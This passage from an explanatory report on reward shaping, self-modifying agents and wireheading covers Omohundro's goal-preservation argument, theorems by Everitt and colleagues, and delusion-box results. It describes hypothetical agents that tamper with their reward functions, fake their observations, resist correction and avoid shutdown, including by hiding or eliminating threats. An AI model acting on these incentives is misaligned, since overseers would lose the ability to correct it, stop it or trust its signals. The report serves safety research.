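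One potential was based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest path around the obstacles. Both rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. All other training settings stayed the same, and each combination of task, view and reward had 10 runs with different random seeds, 160 in total. The table gives the average success rate over all of training, and the share of lava-task episodes that ended in death during the first 500,000 of 3 million training steps.

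| Measure | View | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, wall | 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Success, wall | 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Success, lava | 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Success, lava | 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Early deaths, lava | 7×7 | 22.5% | 53.3% | 28.9% |
| Early deaths, lava | 5×5 | 18.7% | 58.2% | 43.0% |

The shortest-path potential helped in the lava task, where the agent without shaping mainly struggled to find the gap. The evidence is clearer with the smaller view, because with the larger view the improvement over no shaping was only just statistically significant. The straight-line potential had no detectable effect on success in the lava task, and it significantly slowed learning in the wall task with the smaller view.

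The early deaths happen because the potential must be 0 wherever a run ends. Lava ends the run, so stepping into it takes the agent from a negative potential to 0 and earns a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gives about 0.5 for stepping into lava but at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Over a whole run, the discounted shaping rewards add up to 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent that has barely begun to learn may not have learned this yet.

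The experiment also included a non-shaping bonus, which rewarded the agent for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal but didn't penalize it for moving away. None of the 20 agents with this bonus learned either task. Moving back and forth between two squares had a discounted return of about 2, roughly as much as reaching the goal, so the agents went in loops, as the bicycle did.

Some agents with genuine shaping got stuck in loops too. In the wall task with the smaller view, 3 of the 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar considered one possible cause by splitting the shaping reward into two parts:

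γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′).

The first part rewards progress. With γ = 0.99 and a negative potential, the second part is a small positive reward at every step, even if the agent stands still. In the failed runs, the undiscounted rewards totaled between 2.51 and 2.77 when the agent ran out of time, but only about 2.1 when it reached the goal.

To test this explanation, they added 1 to the potential everywhere except at the end of a run. This turned the second part from a reward into a small penalty, but 2 of 10 runs still never learned, while all 10 runs without shaping learned. The reward for standing still therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the cause of the failures remains unknown.

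One possible cause is the critic. If its prediction for each state fell by exactly Φ(s), the shaping would cancel out of the advantages, provided that the software didn't normalise the rewards and handled episode endings correctly. But the potential depends on the agent's position in the whole grid, and the critic's input covers only the area around the agent, so the critic may be unable to learn this correction. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and it covered only two small tasks with one set of PPO settings.

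In Jeon, Heim and colleagues' *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, a simulated humanoid robot learned to run with PPO. Shaping barely sped up learning compared with adding the same quantities directly as rewards, but performance changed much less with shaping when the researchers varied the weights from a tenth to ten times their usual values. To keep training stable, they left the discount factor out of the shaping term, which meant giving up the strict guarantee.

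### Which guarantees hold for which training method

In this table, "shaping" means the exact form, where the potential is 0 wherever a run ends. In a single-step task, this includes adding the same constant to the reward for every answer to a given prompt.

| Training method | Multiplying all rewards by a positive number | Shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the policy with the highest expected return | no effect | no effect |
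| Computing a Boltzmann policy from exact advantages | changes how random the policy is | no effect |
| Finding the best policy with a KL penalty | same as changing the penalty weight | no effect |
| Q-learning with a table, picking the best action with occasional random choices | same as dividing the initial estimates | same as raising the initial estimates by the potentials |
| GRPO on whole-run returns | no effect, apart from rounding and any small constant in the denominator | no effect |
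| GRPO on whole-run returns, without the division | changes the size of updates and the balance with any KL penalty | no effect |
| PPO with a learned critic | depends on what the software normalises and when it adds the penalty | can change learning until the critic has adjusted |

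## Would an agent that can edit its own reward function care about harmless edits?

So far, people have edited the reward function and the agent has worked with whatever it was given. An agent that can change its own code also has to decide whether to make an edit, and we can't predict that decision just from knowing that the edit is harmless. One kind of parcel robot would put great effort into tripling its rewards, while another wouldn't spend a second on it.

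### Omohundro's argument

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A system that can change its own software can affect everything it does afterwards. If a change gives it different goals, it will stop working towards its current ones, so the change is bad by its current standards. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If a malicious arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning books, it would work against what it had wanted before, so an agent that can foresee this will reject the suggestion.

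This argument explains why an agent would refuse to become a book burner, but not how it would treat an edit that doesn't change its behaviour. It also assumes that the agent judges the future by its current goals. Everitt and colleagues stated that assumption explicitly in their 2016 paper and proved what happens with and without it.

In the model, the agent chooses both an action in the world and its utility function for the next step at each time step. It can switch to any utility function without penalty. No real agent has this much freedom, but if an agent that does makes no harmful edits, we needn't worry about one with less. The utility of each step lies between 0 and 1, so the total discounted utility of any course of events is at most 1/(1 − γ).

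The three kinds of agent from the beginning of the report differ in how they score a plan:

| Agent | Scores each future step with | Expects its later actions to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | its present or its future policy (the theorem holds either way) |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will have after the edit |

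### One free edit at Start

Suppose the parcel robot is at Start and can make one edit before it moves. The edit is instant and carries no reward penalty. Without it, the robot will take "long" and then "deliver", for a return of 9. The table shows the return each kind of robot expects if it makes the edit. Potentials not mentioned are 0.

| Edit | Behaviour afterwards | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
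|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | delivers | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Triple every reward | delivers | 27 | 9 | 9 |
| Shaping with Φ(Start) = −20 | delivers | 29 | 9 | 9 |
| Shaping with Φ(Start) = +20 | delivers | −11 | 9 | 9 |
| Reward of 1 for every step | shuttles forever | 10 | 9 | 0 |

The hedonistic robot cares about harmless edits. Shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from every return, so the robot would accept a potential of −20 at Start and refuse one of +20, even though it would deliver the parcel the same way after either edit. It would also accept the constant reward, which gives it a return of 10 if it never finishes the task.

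The realistic robot is indifferent between tripling, either kind of shaping, and no edit. It turns down the constant reward because its future self would shuttle between Start and Midway forever, and its current reward function gives no reward for that.

The ignorant robot has no preference about any of the edits because it assumes it will still deliver the parcel whatever happens to its reward function. If it switches to the constant reward, it will get a return of 0 by its original standards, not the 9 it expected.

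If the edit takes even one time step, the hedonistic and realistic robots choose differently. The hedonistic robot values tripling its rewards at 0.9 × 27 = 24.3, so it still makes the edit. The realistic robot values tripling at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is less than the 9 it gets without the edit, so it leaves its rewards alone.

The agents also behave differently when they can't prevent an edit. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, an earlier forum post, described forerunners of the ignorant and hedonistic agents, and a commenter proposed one that matches the realistic agent. The discussion includes a small game in which an agent chooses A or B twice, and its utility function changes between the two choices:

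| Choices | Original utility | Utility after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

An ignorant agent begins with A because it expects to choose A again and get 10. After the change it chooses B and gets −1, the worst result by its original standards. A hedonistic agent makes the same choices and is satisfied, because it cares about the 10 in the last column. A realistic agent foresees that A will lead to B, so it begins with B and gets 1, which is less than the 10 it would like but better than −1.

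### What the theorems prove

Everitt and colleagues prove in Theorem 14 that a hedonistic agent behaves optimally if it switches to a utility function that always returns 1, whatever else it does. No plan can score more than 1 at any step, so none can total more than 1/(1 − γ), and the switch reaches that total. The parcel robot has no best edit because its rewards have no upper limit. For any edit that gives it a positive return, another could give it double.

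After the switch, the agent's actions in the world no longer affect its score. It may not mind being shut down, or it may become a survival agent, which cares only about surviving to collect more reward. Everitt and colleagues consider a survival agent the worst outcome, because it could be hard to stop. The robot with a constant reward behaves a little like a survival agent, since it keeps the task going for as long as it can.

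Two plans for an ignorant agent have the same value if they differ only in an edit (Theorem 15). The edit doesn't change how the environment responds, and the agent assumes the edit won't change its own later actions either. It therefore predicts the same future for both plans and scores that future with the same utility function. The agent has no incentive to make a harmful edit, but it could still make one by accident.

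By Theorem 16, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. Suppose the agent is about to adopt a policy that would act badly after some observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above 0, so adopting that policy would lower its expected utility. It would do better to take the same action in the world and keep its old policy, so an optimal agent won't adopt the bad one. The same argument applies at every later step.

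The theorem is stated for an agent that edits its policy directly, but it also covers edits to the utility function. A realistic agent always scores the future with its current utility function, so a new one matters to it only through the actions the new function would lead it to take.

Everitt and colleagues admit that their claim that realistic agents perform well by their original utility function is nearly a tautology, since that is what these agents maximise. But the theorem also shows that every optimal policy is safe, even one that chooses at random between equally good options. An earlier result by Hibbard showed only that at least one optimal policy makes no edits, which is also true for ignorant agents.

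### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goals?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the inference that a rational agent will preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time.

In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Southan and co-authors, a critic adapts one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. If she doesn't press a button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. Suppose she paints all day and doesn't press it. On Southan and co-authors' view, she has done nothing irrational, because she worked towards the goal on the first day and no longer had it on the second. The critic replies that her mistake was not pressing the button, because she still wanted a blue wall on the first day and knew she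 wouldn't get one without pressing it.

For a realistic agent the critic is clearly right, because the agent decides on the first day and scores the decision by the goal it has that day. But choosing good means to an end doesn't require an agent to score the future this way. Southan suggests in the discussion that an agent could foresee failing at its present goal and treat the failure as irrelevant, because it won't have that goal by then. The hedonistic agent is another, simpler counterexample, since it maximises utility without keeping its goals.

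So Omohundro's conclusion depends on how an agent evaluates the future, and intelligence alone doesn't guarantee it. A weaker version may hold more widely. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that instrumental rationality biases an agent towards keeping its desires, even if we pick those desires at random.

### When is a realistic agent indifferent?

Let R be a realistic agent's present reward function and R′ the proposed one. If the agent makes the edit, it will follow some policy that is optimal under R′, and it values the edit at that policy's expected return under R. Its present policy is already optimal under R, so the edit can't be an improvement. The agent is therefore indifferent to a free edit exactly when the new policy is also optimal under R in the states that policy reaches.

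Several policies may be optimal under R′, and the agent may not know which of them it would follow. To be sure that it loses nothing, it needs this condition:

every policy that is optimal under R′ must also be optimal under R, in the states that the policy reaches.

Everitt and colleagues give the same condition in a footnote to their 2021 paper on reward tampering. They explain that when an agent wants to "preserve" its reward function, every policy that is optimal under the new function must also be optimal under the old one.

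A realistic agent can be indifferent to an edit that is not policy-invariant, because an edit can remove some optimal policies without adding new ones. Suppose the parcel robot can deliver to the front door or the back door for a reward of 10 each, and an edit raises the reward for the front door to 11. Both doors were optimal before the edit, but only the front door is optimal after it. The robot is indifferent to the edit because going to the front door was already optimal under the original reward.

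The robot would object to the reverse edit, which lowers the front door's value from 11 to 10, because it might then choose the back door. By its present rewards, that would reduce its return from 9.9 to 9, so it will refuse the edit unless it knows it would still pick the front door. A realistic agent can therefore be indifferent to an edit but not to its reverse, even though policy invariance holds equally in both directions.

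Multiplying every reward by 0 fails the test for the same reason. "Long" followed by "deliver" is still optimal, but so is every other policy. If the robot then tossed a coin at every choice, its expected return under the original rewards would be about 5.3 instead of 9. The constant reward of 1 per step does even worse, because it makes shuttling forever the only optimal policy.

The test doesn't cover states that the robot won't reach. With γ = 0.3, the robot takes "short" for a reward of 4 and never visits Midway, so it is indifferent to an edit that removes the reward for delivery. It would refuse the same edit if it started at Midway.

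This could matter for safety rules. A commenter in the forum discussion imagines an agent that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone. If killing wouldn't help it make more paperclips at the next step, an agent that plans only two steps ahead loses nothing by dropping the rule against killing. An agent that looks further ahead and gives even unlikely situations some weight has a reason to keep the rule, but the less likely it thinks it is to need the rule, the weaker that reason is.

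### Rocks and diamonds again

The idea of judging the future by the present reward function is older than these theorems. According to Everitt and colleagues, Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem, while designing the Gödel machine, an agent that can rewrite any part of its own code. His solution was to let the agent simulate possible futures and score them with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation.

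At time k, a standard agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future steps t, where Sₜ is the state and Θₜ is the reward function's settings at step t. A current-reward-function agent instead maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ). It scores each future state using the settings at time k, so changing later settings doesn't directly increase the score.

The agent may still change its mind later, because at the next step it will use whatever reward function it has then. It might push rocks into the goal area for a while and then take them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that take such changes of mind into account from agents that ignore them. The first kind is the same as the realistic agent, and the second is the agent from the beginning of the report that is indifferent to edits by design.

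In the rocks-and-diamonds world, the reward function initially gives +1 per rock and −1 per diamond, and stepping on the user's tile corrects it. The correction multiplies the function by −1, so the best outcome under the original function becomes the worst. The user stands directly below the agent's starting square and a wall blocks the way to the right, so the agent has to cross the user's tile or make a detour.

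The table below shows what the optimal agents do with one diamond and two rocks in the grid. The last two columns show the reward per step once everything is in place.

| Agent | What it does about its reward function | What it gathers | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | sets both parameters to +1 | the diamond and both rocks | 3 | −1 |
| Current function, considers changes of mind | avoids the user and the parameter tiles | both rocks | 2 | −2 |
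| Current function, ignores changes of mind | passes the user and leaves the parameter tiles alone | the diamond | 1 | 1 |

An agent that considers future changes to its reward function predicts that it will gather the diamond if it passes the user. Its current function values the diamond at −1 per step and two rocks at 2, so it takes the detour. It protects its reward function, as Omohundro predicted, but in this case the function is wrong, and the designers would get a better result from the standard agent that tampers with its parameters.

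An agent that ignores changes of mind sets out to gather rocks and passes the user because that is the shortest way. It isn't trying to be corrected, but once it has been, it evaluates plans with the new function and goes for the diamond. Whether designers should build agents this way is a question about accepting correction, discussed later. One drawback is that an agent that doesn't resist corrections also doesn't protect its reward function from accidents.

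Common learning algorithms may fall into one group or the other without anyone planning it. Q-learning updates its estimates as if it will take the best next action, even if it then takes a different one. SARSA, a similar algorithm, uses the action it actually takes, so a later edit can affect its estimates. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that some versions of SARSA may naturally take changes of mind into account and that Q-learning may naturally ignore them.

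### Edits with side effects

Everitt and colleagues need to assume that the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based to conclude that a realistic agent would want only to preserve it. If any of these assumptions fails, the agent may have reason to seek or avoid even a tripling of its rewards.

A reward function is private if it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Suppose the depot gives its best charger to whichever robot has the highest rewards in its code. The parcel robot's reward function is then not private. Tripling its rewards wouldn't change how it delivers, but it would win the charger. If the charger raises the robot's return from 9 to 9.5 by its present rewards, the robot will make the edit. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a general test for this sort of incentive. We take the value, by the agent's present goal, of each future in which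 the goal has changed, and cap it at the value of keeping the goal. If the cap changes which actions are best, the agent had an incentive to change its goal. Here the cap would lower the value of tripling to 9, so the robot would no longer have a reason to do it.

Other agents may also use a reward function to predict future behaviour, and respond to it. Suppose a thief threatens to wreck the robot unless it hands over the parcel. Handing it over is worth 2 to the robot and being wrecked is worth 0, so it gives in. If it changes the reward for handing over the parcel to −5, it will refuse. A thief who can read the new reward function, and who gains nothing from wrecking a robot, has no reason to make the threat. The robot then delivers the parcel and gets a reward of 9, so a realistic robot has good reason to make this edit, even though it changes what the robot would do under threat.

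Omohundro lists commitments like this as an exception to goal preservation and credits the idea to Carl Shulman. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) considers agents whose utility functions others can partly observe. Such a commitment needs this visibility, because a secret edit wouldn't deter thieves.

A reward function is uninformative if it carries no information about how the world works. Suppose the operators know whether the way to Midway is flooded, and they correct odd-looking rewards for "long" only when the way is open. The robot could increase that reward by an amount too small to affect its behaviour and see whether they change it back. The edit is harmless, but the robot would learn from the operators' reaction which route to take. An agent that ignores changes of mind has no incentive to do this if its designers have also made it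 assume that it won't observe its future reward functions.

A reward function is state-based if it scores only the state of the world, not the agent's current reward function. Omohundro describes an agent that breaks this assumption. Its utility is the total time for which its stored utility function has the value zero, so the best thing it can do is replace that function. Few designers would want such an agent, but they might break the assumption in the other direction by penalising every edit. With a penalty of 1, the robot would value tripling at 8 and refuse it.

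Everitt and colleagues argue that realistic agents don't need a penalty for self-modification, and that a blanket penalty would also block edits that make an agent's code run faster without changing what it does. It may be hard to write a rule that allows only those edits.

### Agents with limited computing power

An agent with limited computing resources may prefer one harmless edit to another. Omohundro notes that an agent might delete parts of its reward function that it doesn't expect to use, because storing them takes memory. Omohundro thinks this is unlikely to matter much. Even so, the paperclip maker that was indifferent to dropping its rule against killing would now have a small reason to drop it.

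Some edits make good decisions easier to find. Suppose the robot can only look one step ahead. At Start it compares an immediate reward of 4 for "short" with 0 for "long", so it takes "short". If shaping uses the value of each state as its potential, looking one step ahead is enough for the robot to choose "long". Its return under the original rewards then rises from 4 to 9. A robot that knew it was short-sighted would welcome this edit, but it couldn't easily design the edit itself because it would first have to work out the values.

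An agent that chooses partly at random also has preferences among harmless edits. Suppose the Boltzmann robot has an inverse temperature of 1 and can foresee its own mistakes. The table gives its expected return from Start, always measured in the original rewards.

| Edit | Chance of delivering at Midway | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 8.72 |
| Any shaping | 87% | 8.72 |
| Triple every reward | 99.7% | 8.99 |
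| Bonus of 1 for turning back | 71% | 8.32 |

None of these edits changes the best policy, yet the robot would choose tripling and refuse the bonus. It would go on multiplying its rewards as long as it could, because each multiplication makes its choices less random. Its designers may not want this, since they might have made it choose at random so that it would keep exploring. Everitt and colleagues warn that realistic agents may modify themselves to stop exploring. An agent that is still learning could have further preferences, since harmless edits can also change how fast it learns.

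Imperfect choices are a bigger problem when an agent can make any edit at all. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that evaluate the future realistically but may settle for a plan whose value falls short of the best by up to ε. Such an agent measures the shortfall from where it is now. If an edit does its damage later, the agent discounts the damage, so a large loss in the distant future can look like a small one. Up to a constant factor, the worst-case loss from step t onwards is

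ε/γ^(t−1), or 1/(1 − γ) if that is smaller.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.1 at the first step, about 1 at step 23 and 10 at step 45. Since 10 is the most any policy could get, the agent may have lost everything it originally cared about by then.

Mistaken beliefs don't have this effect. If an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is off by up to ε at each step, its worst-case loss is about 2ε/(1 − γ). With the same numbers, that loss is 2, and it doesn't grow over time. The agent will make mistakes, but it won't adopt a policy that it considers worse.

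These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate like this. They also assume that the agent can make any edit and that nobody corrects it. Still, the result limits what we can conclude from Theorem 16. A long series of edits is harmless if each one passes the subset test exactly, because each set of optimal policies lies inside the one before, but we have no such guarantee if each edit is only nearly harmless.

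### Agents that expect their environment to change

A realistic agent also has to consider where it will be working after the edit. The earlier edit added 2 to the reward for ringing the bell when Ana answers and subtracted 2 when Ben does. A robot is indifferent to that edit if it expects Ana and Ben to keep answering equally often.

Now suppose the robot thinks Ana might start answering nine times out of ten. The edit would then make it ring the bell, which is worth 5 by its present rewards, instead of using the locker, which is worth 6, so it would lose 1 on every parcel. If it thinks there is a 20% chance of this, it expects to lose 0.2 per parcel and will refuse the edit. It would still accept tripling its rewards, because the locker would remain the better choice in either case.

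## Which wireheading arguments survive?

Many writers expect a capable agent to wirehead, in the broad sense of manipulating how its reward is produced or measured. Some expect the agent to rewrite its reward function, while others expect it to feed the function false inputs. They also disagree about what it would do afterwards. Each prediction depends on how the agent evaluates possible futures, so an argument that is sound for one kind of agent can fail for another.

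### Setting the reward to the largest possible number

The simplest argument has three premises:

1. The agent chooses the plan with the highest expected total of the rewards it will receive.
2. It can change the system that produces those rewards.
3. It knows that the change will bring it more reward than anything else it could do.

Therefore, it will make the change.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early argument of this kind about AIXI, according to LessWrong's *Delusion Box*. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an agent with unlimited computing power that can learn any computable environment. Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users couldn't train it with rewards.

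The conclusion follows from the premises, and the incentive can be very strong. Suppose the parcel robot can replace its reward function with one that returns 10 at every step forever, but needs k steps to break into the code and gets no reward while doing so. With γ = 0.9, tampering returns 100 × 0.9ᵏ, while going to Midway and delivering returns 9. A robot that maximises the rewards it receives would tamper even if breaking in took 22 steps.

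Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) ran a similar test in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, using approximations of AIXI on small grids. An agent could look for a tile that dispensed rewards, or step on a blue tile that set all its later rewards to about 10¹⁶. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently chose the blue tile, while weaker planners sometimes missed it. This supports the argument as it applies to agents programmed to maximise received reward, but it isn't evidence about whether other agents would have that aim.

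Without the first premise, the argument would depend on the assumption that larger rewards are better for any agent. But a larger number is no reason to act if the scale has changed too. Tripling the parcel robot's rewards looked like an improvement only when the robot compared a return computed with the new function to one computed with the old. A realistic robot was indifferent to the change.

An agent that maximises received reward, though, aims for the largest total of the numbers that arrive, and the code that produces them is just another part of the world, so the agent isn't confused about scales. If we triple every number it could receive, including those it would get by tampering, its choices stay the same. If we triple only the rewards for honest work, delivering is worth 27 and the robot tampers only if it can break in within 12 steps. Designers could therefore try to make honest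 work more rewarding than tampering, but this won't work if the agent can write any number that their software can.

The argument applies to hedonistic agents and to agents that plan by predicting the rewards they will receive. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski calls this the "easy problem of wireheading". His solution is an agent that evaluates future plans with its current utility function instead of predicting what that function will return later. The realistic agent works the same way.

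A commenter on Heinisch's forum post doubted that any such redesign could help, arguing that every agent selects its behaviour by computing some measure, so any agent that can change the measure will do so if it learns that this would maximise it. But a realistic agent judges that plan by its present measure, so a high output from a different measure later doesn't count in the plan's favour.

### False inputs to an unchanged function

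An agent can also leave its reward function alone and deceive it. This argument is different:

1. The agent scores the future with a fixed function of its observations.
2. It can control what it observes.
3. It can produce observations that score higher than those it would get by doing the task.
4. It chooses the plan with the highest expected score.

Therefore, it will produce the false observations.

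Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* models wireheading with a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent. At each step, the agent gives the box a program that converts the environment's output into the agent's observation. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

Ring and Orseau also estimate how sure the agent must be that the box exists before it uses it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, p is the probability that the box exists, and r is the expected reward without using it. If the agent tries the box, it expects at least p. If it doesn't, it expects at most pr + (1 − p), which generously assumes that it would get the maximum reward if there were no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

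p > pr + 1 − p, or p > 1/(2 − r).

If honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time p passes 2/3.

The theorems about harmless edits don't weaken this argument, because the reward function never changes. Suppose the parcel robot is rewarded for a photograph of a parcel on a doorstep. If it holds an old photograph in front of its camera at Start, it gets 10 immediately, whereas a real delivery is worth 9. If we triple the rewards, these become 30 and 27, so the old photograph is still worth more.

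Judging outcomes by the present reward function doesn't help either if that function scores camera images. In this table, the photograph ends the job, just as a delivery would, and the rewritten function returns 10 at every step while the robot stands still. Both forms of tampering are instant and carry no penalty.

| What the robot maximises | Deliver | Rewrite the function | Show the old photograph |
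|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards it will receive | 9 | 100 | 10 |
| Present function, applied to camera images | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Present function, applied to its model of where the parcel is | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Only the robot in the last row has no reason to tamper. It predicts that showing the photograph will leave the parcel on board, so it scores that plan 0.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) compares a reward-maximising agent with an agent that has a utility function u over states of the world. The first computes the expected value of r, the reward it will observe, while the second computes the expected value of u(s), where s is the state. The observed reward doesn't appear in the second calculation, so the prospect of raising it doesn't affect that agent's choice. Writing u is difficult, because designers may not know how to define a vague goal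 or, if the agent represents the world in a neural network, how to connect the definition to that representation.

A utility function over states also relies on the agent having an accurate model of the world. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad model would have simpler and more serious problems than wireheading, just as someone who mistook a pistol for a hair dryer might shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

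Majha and colleagues raise the harder objection that an agent could edit its beliefs. A cleaning robot rewarded for believing a room is tidy could write that belief into its memory. Whether it would do so depends on which beliefs it uses to judge the plan. If it uses its present beliefs, it predicts that the room will stay dirty and expects to gain nothing. If it counts the rewards that its future beliefs will bring, it has the same incentive as a hedonistic agent.

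Ring and Orseau's argument also applies to some agents that don't maximise reward. An agent with a goal defined by its observations would use the delusion box to produce the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal. An agent that aims to predict its observations would use the box to make them predictable. But an agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box consistently, because it already knows what its own program will produce and can learn more from the outside world.

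### Would a wireheaded agent do nothing?

People who expect an agent to wirehead often disagree about what comes next. One argument predicts that the agent will become harmless:

1. After tampering, the agent receives the maximum reward at every step, whatever it does.
2. All its plans therefore have the same return.
3. An agent has no reason to act if all its plans have the same return.

Therefore, it will do nothing.

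The first two steps are correct for a task that can't end, where a constant reward leaves the agent with no preferences. But the agent also has no reason to stay still. Its behavior depends on how its software breaks ties, and it might keep its motors running as easily as stop them.

If someone can switch the agent off, its plans no longer have the same return. Suppose it receives a constant reward c at each step, and after each step there is a probability q that it will be switched off and receive nothing more. Its expected return is

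c/(1 − γ(1 − q)).

The table shows this return for two values of c. In the last column, the agent also receives a single reward of 10 when it is switched off.

| Chance of shutdown per step | Reward of 1 | Reward of −1 | Reward of 1, and 10 on shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.17 | −9.17 | 10 |
| 10% | 5.26 | −5.26 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.82 | −1.82 | 10 |

With a reward of 1, the agent gains by reducing even a small risk of shutdown. With a reward of −1, it gains by being switched off as soon as possible. The payment of 10 exactly replaces the rewards the agent would miss, so the agent becomes indifferent to shutdown.

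Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a similar result for a version of AIXI that knows its environment. They define death as receiving no more observations, and show that for this agent it is equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 forever. If the agent's rewards are never negative and it has a better alternative, it avoids actions that lead to certain immediate death. If all its rewards are negative, it seeks such actions. Shifting the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 only subtracts a constant from each reward, but it can change the agent's behavior because the value of death stays at 0. Martin and colleagues suggest using the reward range as a tripwire that would lead an agent to terminate itself once it became dangerously intelligent.

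### Surviving to protect the signal

Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-maximising agent with a delusion box can behave exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. Their argument covers a special case in which the agent knows its environment, and its code can take only two forms: the original, which sets the box to give a reward of 1 forever, and a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the reward to 0. The agent therefore gets 1 exactly when its original code is intact, so maximising reward and preserving the code are the same goal.

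The agent must also be able to falsify its reward without losing its other information about the world, which it needs to detect threats. Agents that pursue goals defined by their observations, or that try to predict their observations, may have to replace everything they observe. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might look for a safe state before using the box, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

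The argument that a wireheaded agent will try to survive applies if the agent still adds up future rewards after tampering, can lose them if someone interferes, and knows this. A realistic agent whose utility depends on the state of the world may also protect itself, but it would do so to achieve its original goal.

Even AIXI may misjudge the danger. Suppose it is considering two hypotheses that differ only in that one gives it a 10% chance of dying at each step. Each step it survives shifts the odds towards the safe hypothesis, by a factor of about 8 (1/0.9²⁰) after 20 steps. This happens even if the danger is real, because AIXI only observes the steps it survives. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate of the risk on the path it takes approaches 0, although it may still expect to die if it does something else.

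### Could wireheading leave the agent indifferent among all plans?

In a forum debate about Ring and Orseau's argument, one side asked why a wireheading agent would raise its rewards when it could instead change its planning code so that every possible future counted as perfect. The agent would then be indifferent among all plans, including those that led to it being switched off. The other side replied that an agent would change only its reward and would still care how long the reward lasted.

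The reply is stronger for an agent that understands the consequences, because it has to evaluate the change with the planning code it already has. Suppose it discounts future reward by a factor of 0.9 per step and can secure a reward of 1 per step, but has a 10% chance of being switched off after each step. If it disables its planner, the danger remains and its expected return is 5.26. If it keeps the planner and uses it to remove the danger without losing any reward, its return is 10. It also has no reason to write a larger number into its estimate of future reward, because that doesn't bring any reward. An agent that doesn't know its planning code is part of the world could still break the code by accident.

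If tampering could earn an infinite reward, the agent would be indifferent between tampering now and waiting a thousand steps, as long as it kept some chance of succeeding. An infinite reward is still infinite after any discount, and so is the expected return of a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of getting it. With the finite maximum of 10¹⁶, each step of delay reduces the return by 10%, so the agent has a reason to hurry. Heinisch points out that expected utilities can become incomparable when utilities can be infinite, and suggests a number system with infinities of different sizes. In such a system, 0.9 times an infinite number would be smaller than the number itself, so the agent would again have a reason to hurry.

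In the "Simpleton Gambit", a thought experiment by Orseau and Ring, an agent is offered the maximum utility forever if it gives up its planner and becomes a simpleton that always takes the same action. Suppose the parcel robot is offered 10 per step for standing still. If it maximises received reward, it accepts, because 100 is more than 9. It accepts even if there is only a 10% chance that the offer is genuine. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* warns that an agent that is wrong about the offer can end up with very little and no way to recover. A realistic robot refuses because its present function assigns 0 to standing still.

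Heinisch also considers an agent that waits until the end and scores its entire history with whatever utility function it has then. This agent always accepts the gambit, because the function it ends up with will give the maximum score. A hedonistic agent that scores the current step with its current function accepts only if the later gain outweighs what it gives up now.

### Agents that learn their goal from reward

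Designers who can't write down a utility function may want the agent to learn it from their feedback. This leads to Demski's hard problem of wireheading, in which the agent tampers with the feedback it learns from. Judging plans by a fixed current function doesn't solve this, because the agent is still learning what the function should be.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that the feedback itself is ambiguous. Their reasoning can be put in four steps:

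1. An agent uses its rewards to learn what its goal is.
2. Every reward it has received fits two explanations. People may have wanted the event that led to the reward, or the goal may be the sending of the reward itself.
3. No observation can rule out the second explanation.
4. If that explanation is true, taking control of the rewards achieves far more than doing the task.

Therefore, an advanced agent that gives the second explanation enough weight will intervene in the provision of its reward.

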